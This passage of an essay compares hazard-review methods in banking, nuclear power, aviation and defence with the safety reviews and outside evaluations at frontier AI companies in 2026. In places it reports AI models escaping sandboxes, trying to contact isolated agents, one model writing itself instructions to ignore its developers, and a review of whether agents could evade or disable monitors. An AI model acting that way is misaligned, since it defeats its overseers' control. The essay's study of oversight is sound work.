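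Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. A spokesperson told City AM (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) that the company wanted a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to pace its releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Mint's *'World has to work together...'* that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Amodei read the resignation as a criticism of the industry's speed, and said Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company.

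Two of Anthropic's senior researchers also backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he stressed that he considered current models low-risk. Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". At NASA, by contrast, managers thought the shuttle a thousand times safer than their engineers did. If Marks is right, Anthropic's leaders are aware of this hazard, and Turner's failures of foresight do not explain why the company carries on. Marks gives a better explanation, which is commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

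David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI is closer to Vaughan's theory. He had spent three and a half years there, led the drafting of its current *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic* in October, he wrote that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports his criticism of "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him tracing this to a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

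Robinson added that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. That claim is more useful than a general complaint about culture because OpenAI could easily check it.

OpenAI answered that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had paused training twice by then. Its employees disagreed. The newsletter thezvi quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct" and thought that practices that were good enough a year earlier no longer sufficed. Another employee defended iterative deployment as a great success, arguing that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the company would have learned this by releasing models.

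A letter from July is better evidence of how widespread the concern was than protest resignations, because people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a company's staff. In it, Fortune (2026) reports, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Most of them presumably still had jobs and shares to lose.

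The companies' reviewers are also in a weak position. Ball (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei conceded in a September essay that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". According to a *Financial Times* report cited by City AM, Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

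OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged safety work into research. The Next Web quotes a note to staff in which a senior colleague said safety would now have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. The merger might well reduce structural secrecy, since safety researchers who help build a model learn about its problems sooner. But it also makes them more dependent on the people whose work they are supposed to question. NASA's safety engineers were in a similar position, because they reported to the managers who were under pressure to launch.

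Both companies were preparing in September to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. The planned share sales give them more to lose by admitting a hazard, but also by concealing one, because American law requires companies to describe their risks to investors before selling them shares.

### Hindsight, selection and "culture"

Warnings are easier to see once the outcome is known. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against floods, and three-quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Others heard the same evidence but were also told that a flood had since happened, and most of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

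The same bias affects judgements of the Challenger engineers. The statistician Edward Tufte blamed their charts for failing to show the link between cold and damage. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, and three co-authors replied in 2002 that the engineers had not had all the temperature data Tufte used. The table of 23 flights is easy to draw now, but the engineers had only a few hours and incomplete records.

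Some false alarms also never lead to an inquiry. In 1976 the American government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. A fair test of a past decision uses only what people knew at the time and includes the expense and harm of acting on every warning of similar quality. TEPCO still does badly on this test because sealed doors would have been cheap. The British planners do somewhat better, though a paper on South Korea's experience would have cost almost nothing.

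A harder problem is that all seven cases in the table ended badly. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 organisations work under production pressure, and the disaster rate is 1 in 100 with or without it. Nine of the ten disasters will then occur in organisations under pressure, although the pressure caused none of them. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

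The Onagawa and Tokai plants had the same regulator as Fukushima Daiichi, but their operators protected them better. A weak regulator and commercial pressure therefore did not make the Fukushima accident inevitable. Two comparisons are too few to tell how much each factor contributed.

"Culture" is the explanation easiest to misuse, because an investigator can always find a bad culture after an accident. High-reliability research has the same weakness if an organisation counts as highly reliable only until something goes wrong. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because a system that has had no accident may still have one.

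Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to test their claim. Companies' safety policies should change in response to new evidence about risk if the companies are learning, and loosen under competitive pressure if they are normalising deviance. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety policy dropped persuasion as a risk category and allowed adjustments in response to rivals. Yet the company tightened its controls after the July incident, even though this took significant computing power. The tightening followed a public embarrassment, so it is weak evidence of how the company responds to a warning that only its own staff have seen.

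## Challenge processes and continuous review: how they work and how well

Organisations can ignore a warning for years, so several industries assign people to question risk assessments. In a challenge process, people who did not make an assessment must question it, including what it leaves out. In continuous review, an organisation repeats the assessment on a schedule, or when new evidence or an accident makes it necessary. The pruned fault tree experiment suggests that the main difficulty is that people given a finished list tend to check what is on it and overlook what is missing.

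| Method | Who can stop the activity | Does it look for missing hazards? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Managers, and sometimes the reviewers | Mostly inside models that already exist |
| Stress test | The regulator, by limiting payouts | Only if it starts from failure and works backwards |
| Periodic safety review | The regulator | Yes, if the rules include new research |
| Review after an accident elsewhere | The operator or regulator | Yes |
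| Red team | Usually the people it reports to | Yes, within its permitted scope |
| Pre-mortem | Whoever owns the plan | Yes |
| Protected dissent | Usually managers, sometimes any worker | Yes, if someone has noticed the hazard |
| Safety case | A regulator, where one has to accept it | Only if its authors search before they argue |
| Outside audit | Depends on the law or contract | Usually only within the agreed scope |

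### Effective challenge and stress tests in banks

In April 2011, US bank supervisors asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", in guidance known as SR 11-7. A bank keeps an inventory of its models. Staff who did not build a model examine its theory, data and assumptions, compare its predictions with what happened, and report its limits. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year and for control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use.

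Three federal agencies replaced the model risk guidance SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). Under the new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), reviewers still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get changes made.

A reviewer who lacks any one of these achieves little. Suppose reviewers have a 70 per cent chance of spotting a fault, a 70 per cent chance of reporting a fault they spot, and a 70 per cent chance of persuading managers to act on the report. The bank then corrects about 34 per cent of its faults. Hiring experts who spot every fault would raise this only to 49 per cent. Silicon Valley Bank was subject to SR 11-7 when it changed its assumptions about deposits, so asking for effective challenge was not enough to produce it.

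The new guidance is weaker. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It sets no yearly interval for reviews, which is defensible because a minor model hardly needs checking every year. It also gives the rigour of a review more weight than the reviewers' position in the organisation, but a rigorous reviewer who reports to the model's builder is easy to overrule. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that these are new and changing quickly.

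Under the Federal Reserve guidance, as under SR 11-7, banks should consider whether several models rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. A rating agency that had seriously checked for this might have noticed that it counted diversification twice in mortgage CDOs. But the process starts from an inventory of models, so it doesn't cover hazards that nobody has modelled.

In a stress test, the examiner assumes a disaster and works out how much the bank would lose. The Federal Reserve has tested large banks this way since 2009. It sets figures for variables such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates, and estimates whether each bank would have enough capital left. A poor result raises the bank's capital requirement, and a bank that falls below the requirement faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

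The usefulness of a stress test depends heavily on its scenario. From 2002, a stress test helped set the capital requirements of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guaranteed much of America's mortgage debt. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in 2015 that the regulator had never updated the model's parameters and had assumed too mild a fall in house prices. The government had to take over both companies in September 2008. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, a year before its first federal stress test was due. An earlier test might not have helped much, because the bank's problem was rising interest rates and the severe scenario for 2022 kept short-term rates near zero.

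In a reverse stress test, a bank assumes that it has collapsed and asks what could have caused the collapse. British regulators have required these tests since 2010. Reverse stress tests are better suited to finding an omitted hazard than tests that start from a chosen disaster, though the people answering are usually those who wrote the ordinary risk assessment.

### Ten-year reviews and accidents elsewhere

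Many countries require a periodic safety review of each nuclear plant about every ten years. A 2013 IAEA guide divides the review into 14 subjects, including the condition of equipment, hazards such as floods, the plant's organisation, and lessons from other plants and from research. The operator compares the plant with today's standards, not those of the year it opened, and proposes repairs. The regulator then decides whether the plant may keep running and on what terms. The United States relies on continuous oversight instead. The NRC must normally show that a new requirement would substantially improve safety and be worth its cost.

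The comparison with current standards is the most valuable part because it reopens decisions that everyone has stopped thinking about, such as the 3.1-metre design tsunami that Fukushima Daiichi kept for 45 years. Japan did have periodic reviews in that time, but the IAEA found that Japanese practice on both periodic reviews and the re-evaluation of hazards fell short of international practice. A periodic review will not cover tsunamis if the rules do not require it.

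If reviews take place every ten years and new evidence is equally likely to appear at any time, an average of five years will pass before the next review can consider it. The operator then needs time to build whatever the review recommends. This delay is one reason to review a hazard as soon as it causes an accident somewhere else.

Another reason is that events that almost never happen at a single site happen more often across many sites. Among 400 reactors that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flood in any year, one would flood every two and a half years on average. An operator that studies the other sites can therefore learn about a hazard missing from its own records and list of hazards.

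Continuous review works only if its lessons reach the people who need them. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor had been running at 9 per cent power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send new instructions to every plant of this type. It had not done so by March 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators made the same mistake, but this reactor had been running at nearly full power.

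Operators can also learn too narrow a lesson by looking only for an exact repeat of a past problem. In 2012 the owner of the Doel 3 reactor in Belgium checked its pressure vessel for a type of crack already known from French reactors, and found about 8,000 flaws of a different type. It then inspected Tihange 2, whose vessel came from the same manufacturer, and found about 2,000 more. Anthropic similarly found a different kind of failure when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure.

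### Red teams, pre-mortems and dissent

A red team plays the opponent. It receives a target, a time limit and rules, and tries to defeat the plan or break the system. The Covid-19 Inquiry wanted red teams from outside government to test Britain's emergency plans this way.

The rules of an exercise can decide its result. In the summer of 2002 the American military held an exercise called Millennium Challenge, which cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force. He sent orders by motorcycle to avoid electronic surveillance, attacked with missiles and small boats, and sank 16 simulated ships. The organisers restored the fleet and restricted what he could do next, and he gave up his command in protest. Restarting was reasonable, since thousands of troops were waiting to practise other things, but the restrictions were harder to justify because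 they meant the exercise could no longer show whether the American plan would survive a clever opponent.

AI companies face a similar question when they invite outsiders to attack their models. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new vulnerabilities in two of its models. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, Weedon (2025) praised the invitation but asked who decides what counts as evidence and which risks are worth addressing. Without good answers, red teaming may become a ritual that companies perform to look accountable.

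Good red teams find problems that a checklist would miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team tested one of the company's products and found security faults that seemed useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with another kind of weakness to produce a working attack. A reviewer rating each fault separately would probably have dismissed them all, much as the Reactor Safety Study dismissed fire.

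A pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, costs much less. Before a project begins, the leader asks the team to imagine that the project has failed completely. Each person spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and the team members then take turns reading out their reasons until they have shared them all. The team then changes the plan in response. Because people write their lists separately, the first speaker doesn't set the subject for everyone else, and because the leader has told everyone to assume failure, nobody looks disloyal for naming a weakness.

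Klein overstated the findings of a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which he cited in support of the method. He wrote that, according to the study, imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The experimenters analysed people's explanations but did not test whether the reasons were correct. They also separated two things that usually go together, whether an event is in the past and whether it is certain. People who took the outcome as certain wrote longer explanations, with more reference to specific events, and it made little difference whether the event was in the past or the future.

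In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the pre-mortem itself by giving 178 people a university's plan for an influenza epidemic. A pre-mortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods tested, such as writing a critique or listing pros and cons. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan is bad, so this is still indirect evidence. But a pre-mortem takes perhaps an hour, and participants come up with the problems themselves instead of working from a list. If ERCOT had held one in the autumn of 2020, someone would very likely have mentioned the 2011 freeze.

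Organisations that want more criticism sometimes appoint a devil's advocate. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared this with real disagreement in small groups discussing compensation for an injured person. Some groups included a member who sincerely opposed the majority, and others included one who was openly playing devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led participants to think of more and better solutions than any of the three versions of the role tested, which differed in what the group knew about the person's real opinion. In a related experiment, the devil's advocate made people think of more arguments for the view they already held.

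These were short discussions of a problem in which the participants had no stake, and having more ideas does not necessarily lead to a better decision. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments did find that using a devil's advocate worked better than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. An appointed critic is therefore probably better than none, but if somebody in the organisation actually disagrees, it is better to hear from that person.

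People who disagree usually need protection. An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can file a "differing professional opinion" against an agency decision. A panel that includes one of the employee's nominees reviews the opinion, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. In aviation, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Both systems can reveal hazards that nobody has listed, but neither gives the person reporting the power to stop a flight or a reactor.

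Some companies give every worker the right to stop work, but this helps only if workers recognise the danger. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had that right in April 2010, when a pressure test on their well gave abnormal readings. They persuaded themselves that the readings had a harmless explanation and continued. The well blew out that evening and 11 people died.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod crash

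A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this platform is acceptably safe to operate", divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. An operator cannot run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. This places the burden of proof on the operator, who knows the installation best.

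On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

BAE Systems had written a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, which was supposed to find exactly this kind of danger. When the company handed it over, more than 40 per cent of the hazards were still marked "open" and more than 30 per cent were "unclassified", but it did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash. Nearly everyone involved had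 treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod, which had flown for over 30 years, was safe anyway.

Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, thinks that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In 2011 she proposed that they try to show it is unsafe instead.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault in Nimrod lay in the practice, not the method. Tim Kelly of the University of York had already warned in 2008 against safety cases written for the regulator and then left on a shelf, or written to excuse a design already chosen. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep the method, but with shorter documents written by the people who run the system. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that writers would stop assuming the system was safe. Defenders can also point out that anyone who read the Nimrod documents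 could have seen the open hazards.

This reply is partly fair, because written claims are easier to attack than unwritten ones. But any method looks good if its failures are blamed on bad practice. There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, because the industries that adopted them usually changed much else at the same time. A safety case also depends on its hazard analysis. If that analysis omits a hazard, the system can be dangerous even if the argument has no other flaw. Leveson's suggestion of an independent attempt to prove the system unsafe would be a sensible addition.

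### Who pays the auditor

QinetiQ failed to look properly, and the best evidence on how to get an outside reviewer to do so comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories and published the results in 2013.

About half the factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also remeasured some of the chimneys to check the auditors' readings, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors had routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit. The new system made them 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit, and the factories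 then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of changing who paid the auditors. Auditing an AI company is also harder than measuring a chimney's emissions. Still, AI companies normally choose their own auditors and often pay them too, as companies did in Gujarat before the experiment and as was normal for credit ratings. Even an honest auditor checks only what is in scope, so the Gujarat auditors could not have discovered a pollutant that nobody had asked them to measure.

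### OpenAI's reviews since the July incident

Frontier AI companies have borrowed from most of these methods. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares this work with the older tradition in safety-critical industries.

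OpenAI now wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its guidelines of 28 September cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and the investigation of misbehaviour. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. A safety case therefore offers less assurance here than it does for an oil platform.

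OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages in a model's development and use. OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes during research, employees use it for practical work during internal deployment, and customers get access in external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Reviewers ask whether the protections together are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. Early on, when OpenAI knows least about how the model behaves, the company relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. Later it relies more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding software.

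This closes the gap that left capability tests almost unprotected in July. OpenAI also now continually runs break-out tests like the one it used during the September pause, and the models in them also try to contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests could well uncover another weak point like the shared package service that nobody had listed. But they are meant to find new routes to failures that OpenAI already worries about, and would not reveal, for example, that customers were becoming dependent on a product.

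The reviews are internal, and OpenAI's management holds most of the power to stop a model. The Future of Life Institute (2026) urged OpenAI in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* to stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group. Under the November process, OpenAI "may" take its decisions to the group, so it has some choice about when to do so.

OpenAI's own reviews have held back at least one model. In September the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). This is encouraging, but OpenAI had every reason to look for this fault after July, so the decision is better evidence of how it treats known hazards than of how it finds new ones.

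The board's Safety and Security Committee has more independence. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes a four-person panel that can halt a release or delay it until OpenAI meets certain conditions. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, leads the panel. He sits only on the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company, while the other three members also sit on the company's board.

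Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its questions had delayed a model in practice on many other occasions, and nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, reports and welcomes this testimony. It also notes that the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why, or whether the committee had heard about the sandbox failures before the attack on Hugging Face. The members work part-time, and the coalition found no public sign that they have their own staff.

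The committee's lack of staff may matter more than its legal powers. Its four part-time directors have no researchers, so they mostly learn what the company tells them, much as British ministers relied on officials for follow-up after Exercise Cygnus. There is also a dispute about who prepares the information inside OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

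Any employee at OpenAI can now also flag a suspected incident to its safety and alignment teams. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported on 16 September that the company was introducing this internal process. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI aims to disclose simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex ones can take longer. In one of the first six cases, an unreleased model had written instructions into its own summaries to ignore its developers' messages, a hazard that few lists would have included. If the process had existed in May, the team that saw signs of the message board could have reported them through it.

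### Outside evaluators inside the companies

METR and Redwood Research tested a closer kind of outside review at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* says they wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI was monitoring and to find out whether agents could in principle avoid or disable the monitors.

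Each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found gaps in what the monitoring covered. They also found vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has since fixed in its production safeguards. The researchers have not verified the fixes.

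The external evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the researchers, unlike in some earlier evaluations, could not independently disclose what it had removed. There are good reasons to keep such details private, since a description of how to evade a monitor could help an attacker or even a model. But OpenAI is still the only one checking its repairs, and someone else could check them without publishing how the faults worked.

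The pilot also covered only one safeguard, which OpenAI had chosen to open to review. The researchers looked for faults in it that nobody had listed, which is more than most audits do. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

Anthropic announced a broader arrangement on 15 October, following a September promise by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The table compares the two arrangements, and its information on Anthropic comes from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

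| | OpenAI pilot | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One each from METR and Redwood | Six from METR |
| Access | Code, documents and some staff, with an escort | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Publication | Broad summary | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no company veto |
| Redactions | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | Only narrowly defined ones |
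| Can evaluators discuss the redactions? | Not independently | Yes, without revealing the content |

The six METR staff at Anthropic cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, but other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. A reviewer who receives a single chapter is in much the same position as the people who saw the pruned fault tree, whereas the METR staff can look around inside the company and ask why something is not in the report.

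METR had already shown that it would publish an unwelcome result about Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) released its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It had found serious problems, including a staff survey with a small sample and insufficiently detailed questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took Anthropic's planned changes into account but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR could not require Anthropic to change anything, so its review lacked one part of what a bank's model reviewers would call effective challenge.

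Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank examiner works for an agency with legal powers, while METR's main power is to publish. Legal powers do not guarantee effective oversight either, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had them and were slow to use them.

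The other difficulty is funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Anthropic is also working on in-house safety evaluation with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its part. The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic as saying that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources". The Gujarat experiment supports that view. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies, a condition that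 a large consultancy would find hard to meet.

### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, and the company can usually decide who gets access and what they see. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits. The current law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so internally.

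Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The evaluators test for the risks the company has identified, so its list of risks gets less outside scrutiny than the test results. The EU's AI Office can also evaluate models, and has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

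A company can be more cautious about what it promises when the promise has legal force, as OpenAI's two frameworks show. Its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* commits it to working with third parties on evaluations. Not For Private Gain points out that in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the law, the company says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

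US Senator Richard Blumenthal has proposed a federal law that would make independent audits compulsory. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited OpenAI's July incident as evidence that such a law is needed. The same day, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), though supporting regulation in general commits the company to much less than supporting a particular audit. A law requiring audits could follow Gujarat in assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund. It would also have to let the auditors choose some of the questions in order to catch omitted hazards.
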